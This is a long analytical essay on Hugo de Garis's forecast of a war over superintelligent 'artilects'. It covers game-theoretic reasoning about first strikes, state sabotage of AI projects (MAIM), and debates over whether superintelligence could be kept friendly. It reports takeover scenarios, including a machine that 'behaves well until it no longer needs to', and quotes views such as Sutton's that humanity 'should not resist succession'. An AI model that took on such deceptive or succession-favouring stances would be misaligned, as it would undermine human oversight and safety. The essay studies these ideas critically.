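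A rational Terran government is therefore much more likely to start the war if it expects a quick purge than if it expects gigadeath. The 2008 war looks like a miscalculation, which Fearon's other cause of war, private information, could help explain. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Japanese generals knew that their army was much better than the Russians believed. They could not prove it without revealing how they meant to fight, so Russia kept refusing to compromise. The Cosmists would have the same difficulty, because hiding their forces would invite the attack they are preparing for, but revealing them would show the Terrans where to aim.

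The asteroid colony would have an even harder time making its threat believable, because it would claim to have a doomsday weapon whether or not it had one. It could hardly demonstrate a brain-destroying plague without releasing it.

### When an agreement could hold

Fearon pointed out that a rising power can avoid a preventive attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too. The Cosmists could likewise accept a limit on machine intelligence and let inspectors into every laboratory.

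A rising state in Fearon's argument controls its own army, so the question is whether it will keep its word. The Cosmists, by definition, would not control the artilect, so even a sincere promise that it would leave people alone should not reassure the Terrans. An agreement would have to prevent the machine from being built or give the Terrans good evidence of how it would behave.

Preventing it depends on whether inspectors can find the work. De Garis feared that molecular technology would let people build artilects in their basements. AI development in the 2020s has been easier to find. Companies train the largest models on hundreds of thousands of chips, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. Inspectors could count the chips without spying on people at home. It would be harder to check what the chips were doing, and harder still if better methods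 let researchers use far fewer of them.

Mutual deterrence is less promising, at least in the form de Garis imagined. During the Cold War, both superpowers had nuclear weapons that could survive an attack, and neither expected the other to become invincible. The standoff with the asteroid would last only until the colony finished its artilect. The Terrans might be afraid to attack, but they would know that waiting made their position worse.

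Past cases are somewhat reassuring. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. In the early 1960s, American officials considered striking China's nuclear programme and decided against it. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but it did not target the population, and no wider war followed. Iraq then pursued the bomb in secret. Fearon thought that even in 1914, when Germany's leaders feared the growth of Russian power, the preventive motive only made them more willing to take risks and did not cause the war by itself.

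### Believers without an army

Fearon's argument is about states, which he treats as single actors that can weigh costs and make decisions. Cosmists and Terrans are people who hold an opinion, and many of them, like de Garis, half agree with the other side. They may live on the same street or belong to the same family, so bombing a city's Cosmists would also kill its Terrans.

Private groups cannot easily match the violence of a state. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese sect with trained chemists, tried to start an apocalyptic war. Its attempts at biological weapons failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. De Garis's assassins and arsonists are believable on that scale, but terrorism would have to become about a hundred million times deadlier than the subway attack to reach gigadeath.

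Believers have fought major wars after capturing a state or part of an army. The Bolsheviks had a few tens of thousands of members at the start of 1917, took power that autumn, and then fought a civil war in which millions died. De Garis compared the artilect question to the conflict between capitalism and communism, and the comparison supports his case. A Terran party that seized a government could carry out a purge. To fight back on the same scale, the Cosmists would need a government too, or the support of armed forces. De Garis expected the American and Chinese defence ministries to be full of Cosmists, who could provide that support. But if those ministries backed the Cosmists, the war would probably divide along national borders, and the generals would be fighting for their countries as much as for the artilect.

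Scattered movements are also harder to make peace with. A Cosmist leader could not sign a treaty that bound every researcher, and fanatics might keep shooting executives even if Terran leaders agreed to stop. A conflict between loose movements would probably kill fewer people than a war between states, but the killing might go on for a very long time.

### States that sabotage each other's AI

In a more recent version of the first-strike argument, the main actors are governments. It appears in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They define "superintelligence" as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that sees a rival approaching it has reason to fear that the rival may keep control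 of the machine and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and get everyone killed.

"Superintelligence Strategy" expects states to sabotage any project that threatens to give one country dominance. The attacks could begin with covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks, the bombing of data centres, and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. The hope is that the threat of sabotage will usually be enough to deter such projects. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

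The reasoning in the first three of de Garis's steps is almost unchanged, but the sides are different. The United States and China both want advanced AI, and each opposes its rival's project, as the Terrans would, while running its own. The target is now the machine itself rather than the people who want it. That makes the first attack far less deadly, but also more tempting, because the attacker would lose less by it.

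Critics have concentrated on whether anyone could tell when to attack. Peter Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually, with no obvious moment to respond. Hendrycks has suggested responding when thousands of AI systems are doing AI research with no people involved. He expects the resulting rise in ability to take months, leaving time to notice and disrupt it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this point is about as late as anyone could react, and that the rise might be faster. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge.

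Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat is supposed to apply when a rival crosses a line, and without inspections nobody can see whether it has.

Sabotage would also probably do no more than delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one if somebody corrupts the latest version. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotage each other, and both continue more slowly. If a state can threaten only a delay, a rival that hopes to dominate the world may accept it. The state would then have to threaten something worse, which would bring back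 the danger of a wider war.

The victim may also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, but in a winner-takes-all race they might make the opposite choice. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* warns that deterrence fails when a country fears losing its sovereignty more than it fears destruction.

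Researchers disagree about whether superintelligence would bring dominance. Oscar Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's reasoning to the question. He thinks it more likely than not that a country that built superintelligence alone would gain a lead nobody could resist, and that no treaty could then restrain it. Fearon is more sceptical. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI will not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike. The attacker could never rehearse the strike, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep their controls off any network. If he is right, a country could fall far behind in AI and still be too dangerous to invade, which weakens the case for striking first.

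Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack even if it was wrong to expect its rival to disarm it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether advanced AI could lead states to start a war, either to deny its advantages to a rival or to secure them for themselves, and set out a framework of the variables that shape that risk. A war to secure those advantages would reverse de Garis's roles, because the side that wanted the machine would strike first.

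In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that the urge to sabotage the rival exists whether or not anyone approves of it, and that governments can only try to make it more predictable. This is a reasonable defence of planning for sabotage, but it does not show that the plan would keep the peace.

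Other proposals try to make an attack less attractive. MIRI wants governments to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can see. It accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. RAND, an American research organisation, has published a strategy that would not change the pace of AI but would help the country withstand an attack. Delaney wants reliable lie detection for leaders who sign treaties, and AI systems that refuse to help their own country subjugate others.

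Only the last idea would do much to reassure de Garis's Terrans. They could believe everything the Cosmists said and still fear the artilect. If someone could build a machine that would reliably not harm people, the Terrans would lose their main reason to strike, but de Garis did not think anyone could guarantee this.

### A line through three wars

De Garis estimated the number of dead by extrapolating from past wars, not from any of his scenarios. He graphed the deaths in major wars, with 1 million for the Napoleonic wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. Continuing the curve to the late 21st century gave him billions. His 2008 paper also mentions that about 300 million people died for political reasons in the 20th century, but that total covers the whole century, not one war.

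The arithmetic works if deaths multiply by a constant factor each year, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Deaths grow 75-fold in 137 years, from 1 million in 1805 to 75 million in 1942. Another 138 years at that rate gives about 6 billion deaths in 2080. But 1 million is too low for the Napoleonic wars. Most historians' estimates, including civilians, are between about 3 and 6 million, and starting the line at 5 million lowers the forecast to about 1 billion.

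The choice of wars matters even more. De Garis left out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed at least 20 million people between 1850 and 1864. All the lines below end with 75 million deaths in 1942.

| Where the line starts | Deaths double every | Forecast for 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic wars, 1 million in 1805 | 22 years | about 6 billion |
| Napoleonic wars, 5 million in 1805 | 35 years | about 1 billion |
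| Taiping Rebellion, 20 million in 1857 | 45 years | about 0.6 billion |
| First World War, 20 million in 1916 | 14 years | more than 80 billion |

The last forecast is about eight times the world population the United Nations expects in 2080. A line through two of de Garis's three data points can therefore give an impossible result, depending on which two are used.

Part of the rise is due to population growth. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive, and the Taiping Rebellion nearly 2%. The Mongol conquests of the 13th century may have killed a larger share than either, though the estimates are very uncertain. Six billion deaths in 2080 would be well over half of humanity, a far larger share than in any recorded war.

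The line also fits the wars since 1945 poorly. It implies about a billion deaths in a major war by 2026, but the deadliest wars of the period, in Korea, Vietnam and Congo, killed a few million people each. De Garis could fairly reply that his figure applies only to a war between great powers using their best weapons, and that no such war has happened since 1945, but then the graph has had no new data point for more than 80 years.

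### What the record of war sizes can support

Aaron Clauset's *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018) covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and counts only battle deaths. New wars began at a fairly steady rate of about one every two years. Their death tolls varied enormously, and among the larger wars, each tenfold increase in the minimum death toll left roughly a third as many wars.

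When sizes vary like this, the record for the deadliest war tends to rise over time even if nothing about war is changing, just as someone who keeps rolling dice will eventually beat their best score. Three record-breaking wars in a row are therefore weak evidence of a trend. Clauset found that a process with no trend could easily have produced both the violent period from 1914 to 1945 and the quieter one since. He calculated that the quiet would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be good evidence that large wars had become rarer.

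Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb reached a similar conclusion in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), which covers more than 500 conflicts from the last two thousand years and adjusts the deaths for population. They found no trend in either direction. They also warned that the average of past wars understates the danger, because the worst wars are so rare that the record probably doesn't include the worst that could happen. On average, more than a century passes between conflicts that kill over ten million people, so a few peaceful decades are weak evidence that war is declining.

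Neither study supports de Garis's rising line or rules out gigadeath. Clauset extended his model to a war with a billion battle deaths and got a median wait of about 1,300 years, with a range from under 400 to more than 11,000. The median implies about a 5% chance in any one century, which is alarming for a war of this size but far from de Garis's near certainty. The estimate also extrapolates far beyond the size of any past war, and the model contains no information about weapons.

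Existing nuclear weapons could kill as many people as de Garis predicts, which supports his forecast better than his graph does. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could die after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, most of them from hunger as smoke blocked the sunlight and harvests failed. But governments control these weapons, and the number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. The quarrel over artilects could kill billions only if it drew in the nuclear powers or if somebody invented the plague that de Garis gave to his miners.

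## Prophecy or provocation: the reception from 1997 to 2013

The people who first heard the forecast wanted to know whether de Garis was serious, and some wondered whether he was sane. Few checked its arithmetic. *Wired* published its first interview with him, by Kristi Coale, on 28 August 1997. His Wikipedia entry, *Hugo de Garis*, gives the headline as "The Architect of Man's Demise". A summary by Hal Finney, a programmer later known for receiving the first Bitcoin payment, reached the Extropians mailing list the same day. The list was a friendly audience for de Garis, since its members hoped that technology would free people from ageing and other biological limits.

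### Teams on a mailing list

Finney compared the scenario with one by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who also expected intelligent machines to move into space. In Moravec's version, the machines leave the Earth alone for some time while their skills mature. In de Garis's version, the Terrans set out to destroy the Cosmists, who have to develop weapons as fast as they can.

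Moravec and de Garis mostly agreed about the machines but disagreed about how people would respond to them. In Moravec's forecast, humans let a stronger power develop nearby, which makes sense only if they trust it or cannot reach it. He had a reason to expect trust, since he predicted that "antisocial software would sell poorly" (quoted in Geraci 2010, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*) and that companies would soon stop making it. People would then have lived with well-behaved machines for years before any left the planet. But customers can reject software only for faults they notice, and the Terrans fear a machine that behaves well until it no longer needs to.

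Finney himself seemed more struck by how little de Garis had built. The current project was a brain of a million neurons, and Finney concluded that de Garis had "a ways to go before his machines take over". In *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, posted that December, Broderick (1997) recalled an earlier "flurry" on the list about the billion-neuron plan, and went back to de Garis's website to see whether he was on schedule. Some of these readers had known about de Garis's engineering plans before they knew about his forecast of war.

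The war came up on the list again in September 1999. In *Artilects & stuff*, Den Otter (1999) quoted de Garis's statement that the war was almost inevitable, and pointed to a website where people could apparently join a Cosmist or a Terran team. Den Otter supposed that he was a Terran, "though it sounds a bit Luddite", and noticed that de Garis seemed to be heading both teams.

Another member, Spike Jones, asked which team he should join. He believed that artilects were extremely dangerous but that nobody could stop them indefinitely, so responsible people had to develop them carefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would co-found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence the following year, jokingly suggested "the Grown-Ups Team". Yudkowsky (1999) explained that it was for people who thought AI considerably more dangerous than hell but still less dangerous than humans. De Garis had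 no name for people who wanted artilects built but would not accept a serious risk of extinction, and Jones and Yudkowsky both seemed to belong to that group.

Yudkowsky also complained that de Garis lived in a "fantasyland" where the two camps would settle things in a planetary debating match instead of by war. But the forecast that den Otter had quoted the day before was of a war that would kill billions. Yudkowsky seems to have reacted to the two camps and overlooked the deaths. His mistake is understandable, because a website that invites people to pick a side looks like preparation for a debate.

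Den Otter then decided that he would rather join an "uploading team", whose members would copy their minds into computers and become the superior beings themselves. In a second reply, Yudkowsky (1999) argued that uploading did not avoid the problem. If an uploaded den Otter kept any of his motives as he rose to superhuman intelligence, the same pattern could be used to create a reliably benevolent machine. If motives cannot survive the rise, the upload ends up as alien as any other artilect, and den Otter gains nothing by having been human first. Anyone who thinks safe machines are impossible because minds change when they improve themselves therefore has no reason to expect uploading or implants to turn out better.

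The thread also turned to fiction when Veverka (1999) answered Jones's question by recommending a series of novels by Gregory Benford about a war between people and machines.

### "Total flake" or genius

In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis called credibility his most pressing problem. An American literary agent had told him that an earlier draft was well written but "fantastical", which would make it very hard to sell. He had also spent about a year trying to persuade Peter Singer, the Princeton philosopher known for his work on animals and poverty, to write a book on "Artilect Ethics". Singer replied that he could not decide between the "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time" views of de Garis's ideas. De Garis printed the reply and praised Singer's open mind. Elsewhere in the manuscript, he wrote that he hoped readers who thought his work crankish would see that he was at least "a competent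 crank".

Other researchers were less patient. The Wikipedia entry *Hugo de Garis* quotes the AI researcher Chris Malcolm, who called the forecasts "entertaining science fiction horror stories" that happened to have caught the media's attention. It also quotes Kevin Warwick, an advocate of brain implants, who compared the scenario to the "hellish nightmare" of certain films. Neither remark is much of an argument, since a future that resembles a film can still happen, and "hellish nightmare" describes how bad the war would be without giving any reason to think it unlikely. Warwick was also an odd person to dismiss the danger, since he had suggested cyborgs as a possible defence against it.

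Ben Goertzel gave a more considered judgement around 2001, in his profile *Hugo de Garis*. It opens with a colleague asking him whether de Garis was "truly insane or not", and Goertzel answered that he certainly was not. Goertzel admired the hardware but found the political predictions much less convincing. He doubted that there would be another world war, and if one came he expected it to be about "old fashioned concerns like religion and money and national pride". Yet he called de Garis's dilemma "real and inescapable", and predicted that the quarrel between AI's boosters and its detractors would be a huge part of public debate in the coming century, mixed up with more familiar conflicts.

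This forecast is more modest than de Garis's and needs fewer things to go wrong. It still allows for a war in which AI matters a great deal. If two countries fought because each feared that the other's machines would let it dominate, a historian could list national pride as the cause and still say there would have been no war without the machines. De Garis himself expected rivalry between the United States and China to drive the research. Goertzel mainly disputes the idea that people would kill one another by the billion as Cosmists and Terrans, and history supports him on this, since movements of believers seldom have armies.

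Goertzel also compared de Garis with two other technologists who were then warning about technology, Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems and Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality. Both continued to work in computing, but their work was only indirectly related to the technologies they warned about. De Garis was building artificial brains while warning that such work might destroy the world.

### The campaigner

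De Garis himself supplied the best evidence that he was putting on a show. In the 1980s he had campaigned in Europe as a "masculist", urging men to stop supporting women who expected to live off their husbands' money. In the vocabulary he invented for the campaign, these women were "fluffies", men who supported them without question were "robots", and financially independent people were "FIPs". He warned young fluffies that they would need a career if they wanted to find a man. By his own count, he appeared in the media more than 150 times in half a dozen countries.

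He told this story in the manuscript because he thought it explained what he was doing now. He wrote that he had learned in his masculist years that he could push "a new ideology to the media", and cosmism was the next one. In both campaigns, de Garis coined names for opposing types of people and warned that a conflict between them was coming. He hoped for a Hollywood blockbuster about the artilect, since he thought a film would probably spread the message better than anything else, and reported "significant nibbles" from filmmakers.

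Publicity also helped de Garis as a scientist. He believed that his fame had made his Japanese laboratory known around the world, which helped to offset his open contempt for Japan. In an article for *Times Higher Education*, he described the robot kitten, predicted that it would be "very entertaining", and then warned that godlike brains might one day exterminate humanity. Such warnings promoted his research, because if artificial brains could become gods, the man building the first ones must be doing very important work.

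De Garis wrote, "So publicly I'm Terran," but said that privately he was a Cosmist. He disclosed this in the introduction to a book for the general public and explained that he was divided, which makes the difference seem less insincere than it would by itself. He would be proud to be remembered as the father of the artificial brain, but the thought of being called the "father of gigadeath" horrified him. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he said that living with the consequences had taught him something of what genocide means.

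The dates support his sincerity too. If de Garis had wanted headlines, he probably would not have started in 1989 with six pages for AI researchers, eight years before *Wired* called. He also kept to the subject after he no longer had a laboratory to promote. He retired in 2010 and gave Singularity Weblog a 90-minute interview about his "doomsday book" in 2012. The following year, an extract from the documentary *Singularity or Bust* appeared online, and in it he describes the war again. By then the forecast had been damaging his credibility with his colleagues for over a decade.

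De Garis continued to build artificial brains while warning about where they might lead, which was consistent with his view that dangerous machines were still decades away. That answer to a charge of hypocrisy is less reassuring if his timetable may be wrong, since his own research was meant to shorten it.

It is less clear what de Garis thought the debate would achieve. He wrote that he lay awake looking for a realistic way to avoid gigadeath and had failed to find one. Yet by his own account the war could happen only if the two camps had years to form, and a long public debate would help them do so. Someone who dreaded the war above all else would therefore have a reason to keep quiet. De Garis campaigned anyway, because he thought humanity had a right to choose before the Cosmists chose for it. This suggests he cared more about the choice than about preventing the war, which is consistent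 with his view that it would be a "cosmic tragedy" if artilects were never built.

I think de Garis believed in the dilemma but exaggerated his certainty about the outcome. The early papers describe the dilemma and the conflict he expected, but they give no death toll. He added the billions of deaths and the words "almost certain" later, when he was addressing the public, and he admitted that he had drawn the two camps starkly for dramatic effect. Readers can therefore discount his confidence without deciding whether he was a prophet or a showman. His motives don't affect the strength of the argument for a first strike.

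### The book and the BBC

After the 2005 book, the forecast was easier to find but still hard to classify. Christianity Today's *Human Nature on Trial* (2006), a bioethics column, likened it to the premise of a summer science-fiction blockbuster but added that de Garis "isn't just musing". The columnist would not say whether the forecast was science fiction, and sent readers to de Garis's website to see what "some of the boosters of transhumanism" expected. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human physical and mental limits. The column's next item was the recall of Magic Nano, a German bathroom cleaner, after at least 77 people reported breathing problems. In this context, the artilect became one more reason to distrust people who wanted to remake human nature, and the column left out de Garis's own doubts about building it.

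Bayley's *How AI kills with professor Hugo de Garis*, an interview for Vice, has the tone that much of the press adopted. It says that the coming decades will kill the reader, the writer and de Garis's grandchildren, and remarks that this "sounds pretty interesting". This kind of publicity brought de Garis the attention he wanted but not the discussion, because an interviewer who treats the end of the world as a good story has no need to ask whether step three of the argument follows from step two.

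The BBC at least gave de Garis an opponent, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who represented the hopeful future in *Human v2.0*, an episode of the science series *Horizon* broadcast on 24 October 2006. TheTVDB's *Human v2.0* (2009), an entry in an online television guide, says that by 2029 computers will rival the human brain, and people will either download themselves and live forever or face a race of destructive machines. The BBC's website invited viewers to vote on whose predictions they found more likely, Kurzweil's or de Garis's.

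The Register's *BBC abandons science* (2006) complained that *Horizon* had "unearthed four cranks" and might as well have interviewed people who think the Earth rests on a ring of turtles. Its main objection was the lack of opposing voices. Kurzweil's claims went unchallenged, although the BBC could have called on the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher Mary Midgley. That objection is fair, because two people who agree that superhuman machines are coming and differ only over what happens next do not give viewers both sides of the question.

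### Merging or drowning

Kurzweil and de Garis both extrapolated from the growth of computing power, expected machines far beyond the human level, and described the prospect in religious terms. Kurzweil expected human-level machines by 2029, while de Garis thought they would take much longer. Their main disagreement, though, was about who would be on the other side in a war over such machines.

Kurzweil thought there would be no opposing side, because he and many transhumanists expected people to merge with their technology and advance with it. 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012) summarises this view. De Garis answered that humanity "won't be augmented, it will be drowned", repeating his old objection that the artificial part of a cyborg would dwarf the human part.

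Yudkowsky's answer to den Otter is a better objection to Kurzweil. Merging with machines may be a more pleasant route, but it keeps human values in charge only if those values can survive an enormous increase in intelligence, which is the hardest part of the problem. Anyone confident that they can should be equally willing to consider a machine built with good values from the start.

On the likelihood of war, though, Kurzweil has a stronger case than de Garis allowed. For a war to kill billions, the people who refuse to merge with machines must be numerous, frightened and still able to fight. In the early years they would be able to fight, but the merged people would be neighbours with slightly better memories, who would give them little cause for fear. By the time the merged people had become alien, those who had refused would have little chance against them. De Garis's Terrans would therefore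 have to fear what is coming enough to attack while it still looks harmless, and persuade millions of others to join them.

This can happen, since governments have started wars over dangers that were years away. It would be easier if the change came in large, visible jumps, or if a rich minority merged first and kept the technology to itself, and much harder if implants spread the way spectacles and mobile phones did. Neither Kurzweil nor de Garis could know in 2006 which pattern to expect. Kurzweil's forecast required the technology to be cheap and popular almost everywhere, while de Garis's required only that one large group be left out or refuse.

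### An apocalypse without the saved

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religious studies at Manhattan College, offered the most detailed academic reading of this family of predictions. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to be transformed so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found the same features in popular books about robotics, whose writers are unhappy with slow, forgetful, mortal brains, expect intelligent machines to fill the universe, and plan to join them by uploading their minds. Geraci's 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, follows these ideas from the laboratory into the online game world Second Life.

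Geraci's central texts are by Moravec and Kurzweil, and he treats de Garis's 2005 book as a supporting one. In the 2010 article, Geraci cites it for the ideas that a new religion is needed, that biological life can never think as well as machines, and that the laws of physics may favour the rise of superior intelligence. He also lists de Garis among writers who consider the transition morally good.

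De Garis fits the first feature very well and the second fairly well. He complains constantly about how brief and stupid human life is, and his artilects roam the cosmos forever. He doesn't fit the third. Ancient apocalypses promised that the faithful would be saved, and Moravec and Kurzweil promise them new bodies and even a return of the dead, but de Garis promises his followers none of this. The Cosmists may well be exterminated by the artilects they build, and he expected to die in his bed before the artilects arrived. Unlike the ancient writers, he did not know which side was evil. His book also gives the case against building artilects its own chapter, so it is only half true that he thought the transition good.

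In another way de Garis is closer to them than Kurzweil is, because his story has a final battle. Geraci's theory could help explain why the story is so memorable and so popular with journalists, since people raised on the Book of Revelation already know the plot. If so, the forecast's popularity is only weak evidence that it is true, because people would repeat it either way, though the familiar plot is not evidence against it. Geraci wrote that such promises matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they shape public debate and funding. He also credited the authors with "intellectual honesty" in stating their spiritual aims, and de Garis had been open about his.

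Geraci's comparison with Japan raises a different doubt about de Garis's forecast. In Shinto, sacred power can be present in manufactured things as well as in rocks and rivers. Priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots, and in 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton built to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession. Geraci argues that this heritage makes it easier for the Japanese to welcome robots into public life. De Garis lived in Japan for eight years, but he described the quarrel over artilects as one that would divide people everywhere. If religious background affects how people see intelligent machines, the Terrans may be much stronger in some countries than in others, which would make a worldwide ban harder to agree on and a conflict more likely to follow national borders. The evidence is thin, however, because accepting industrial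 robots does not show how people would respond to a machine that might exterminate everyone.

### The quarrel with the Singularity Institute

By 2008 some researchers were openly trying to build general intelligence. De Garis addressed them directly in his short version of *The Artilect War*, which he wrote for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, part of a series that Goertzel helped to establish. These researchers were the most likely to be Cosmists, or at least to be called Cosmists.

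Some of them thought engineering could remove the danger. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported from a meeting of about 600 people that the Singularity Institute had convened in San Francisco. The institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), chiefly wanted to make sure that the first smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to people.

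In August 2012 de Garis attacked this goal in an essay for the website of *Humanity Plus* magazine, and said he had lost patience with transhumanists in general. According to 33rd Square, he called the idea of a machine that would stay friendly through all its later redesigns "ridiculous, utterly human oriented, naïve and intellectually contemptible". He gave five arguments, most of which he had been making since 1989.

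In one argument, which he called "The Tail Wagging The Dog", de Garis claimed that people are too stupid to anticipate the motives of a creature trillions of trillions of times above them, so it is absurd for them to try to control it. But the Institute hoped to choose what the first such creature wanted and give it a reason to keep wanting it, which did not require anticipating all its motives. Whether anybody can do that is uncertain, for the reasons discussed with the original dilemma. The difference in intelligence does not settle the matter, because a much cleverer being can still care about something simple. Most human beings, for example, still like sugar, though they got the taste for it from genes that have no intelligence at all.

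The argument from "Unpredictable Complexity", which de Garis had already attributed to the Terrans in 2001, is better. In the essay he contrasted artilects with conventional computers, which he considered predictable. He was wrong about the contrast, since today's large neural networks run on fairly conventional chips and are still hard to predict. A related argument was that engineers would inevitably use genetic algorithms, but "inevitably" is too strong. If one method produces machines that nobody can check, engineers have a reason to look for another, and the Institute existed to persuade people to do so.

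De Garis also worried about cosmic rays. Molecular circuits would be so small that a passing particle could alter them, and an altered artilect might acquire goals that conflict with ours. This is the weakest of the technical arguments, because engineers already protect spacecraft computers from the same problem. In the simplest method, the machine stores each bit three times and uses the majority value. If the chance that any one copy flips between checks is one in a million, the chance that two of the three flip is about three in a trillion. A machine that cared about its goals would have good reason to take such precautions. Mistakes in the original goals are more worrying, because all three copies would contain them.

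De Garis's remaining argument was political. He wrote that Terran politicians would never accept the Institute's assurances because the stakes were too high. They would outlaw artilects before anyone could build one, so money spent on making artilects friendly was wasted. 33rd Square considered this by far the weakest of the five arguments, and compared it to saying that nobody will ever clone a human being because the law forbids it. But bans on human cloning seem to have held, which weakens the comparison.

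De Garis's own forecast is a more serious problem for the argument. In his 2001 scenario, the ban drives the Cosmists underground, and they keep trying to build an artilect until they succeed. Research on friendly machines would be most useful in that world, because it would matter enormously whether the builders knew how to make the artilect safe. His objection works only if the ban lasts forever, and in that case there need be no artilect and no war over it.

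De Garis and the Institute both thought that superhuman machines were possible, that they could exterminate humanity, and that most AI researchers were paying too little attention. They disagreed about whether the danger was a technical problem that somebody might solve. The Institute could not show in 2012 that it had a solution, but de Garis could not show that none existed, so his contempt seems misplaced. When every human life is at risk, even a modest chance of finding a solution justifies spending a good deal of money on research. He had a stronger case if he meant that people should not start building artilects while relying on research that had yet to succeed.

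### Another meaning for "Cosmist"

In 2010 Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto*, which gave de Garis's best-known word, "Cosmist", a meaning of its own. *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011) calls the book a "futurist treatise". Goertzel took inspiration from the Russian cosmists, some of whom had hoped to conquer death and settle other planets. He made joy, growth and choice the central values of his philosophy. His Cosmists expect people to merge with technology and spread through the universe, and they are willing to create new kinds of minds.

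Goertzel's Cosmists do not have to believe that building godlike machines would justify exterminating humanity. De Garis defines Cosmists by their willingness to accept that outcome. This willingness is hard to reconcile with a philosophy that values choice, because the people exterminated would not have chosen it. By de Garis's definitions, many of Goertzel's Cosmists would count as Cyborgs, and others would belong to the team that Spike Jones was looking for in 1999.

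## 2015 to 2026: accelerationists and pause campaigners beside Cosmists and Terrans

In the 1990s, the people who tried to place themselves among de Garis's Cosmists or Terrans were mostly subscribers to a mailing list. From 2015 on, people who ran or paid for AI laboratories took up similar questions, and by 2023 newspapers had names for two of the camps. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. Pause campaigners want to halt development of the most capable AI, either temporarily or permanently. A few accelerationists hold Cosmist views without using the name, but most do not, and most pause campaigners are not Terrans.

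### Page and Musk

The best-known exchange took place at a party in California. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, sat down by a fire pit with Elon Musk on the first night of Musk's 44th birthday celebrations in July 2015. Page predicted that people would merge with intelligent machines, that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, and that the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would then destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future.

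Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* reports that Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the quarrel at a party in 2013, but Musk dated it to 2015 when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he told the jury, according to Roytburg's (2026) *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Musk was accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose, so he had a reason to make that purpose sound dramatic. Page's side also comes from other people, but Metz and colleagues spoke to two of the party guests, and an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* agrees with their report. In both accounts, Page thought digital life was the desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong.

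Page's view is close to Cosmism, although his hope of merging makes him partly a Cyborg. Musk would belong to all three camps in de Garis's scheme. He took humanity's side like a Terran, but he responded to his fear of Google's laboratory by cofounding another, OpenAI, whose chatbot started the present race. De Garis had forecast that people frightened by a laboratory would try to close it. Musk also founded Neuralink, which he described in court as a route to safety through "AI-human symbiosis", and later the AI company xAI.

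### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, has made the most careful recent case for letting machines succeed us. He helped create reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, in 2025. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes a 2015 talk in which Sutton imagined that AI had killed everyone and asked whether it was so bad that humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In 2023 Sutton said that AI might displace us and that "we should not resist succession".

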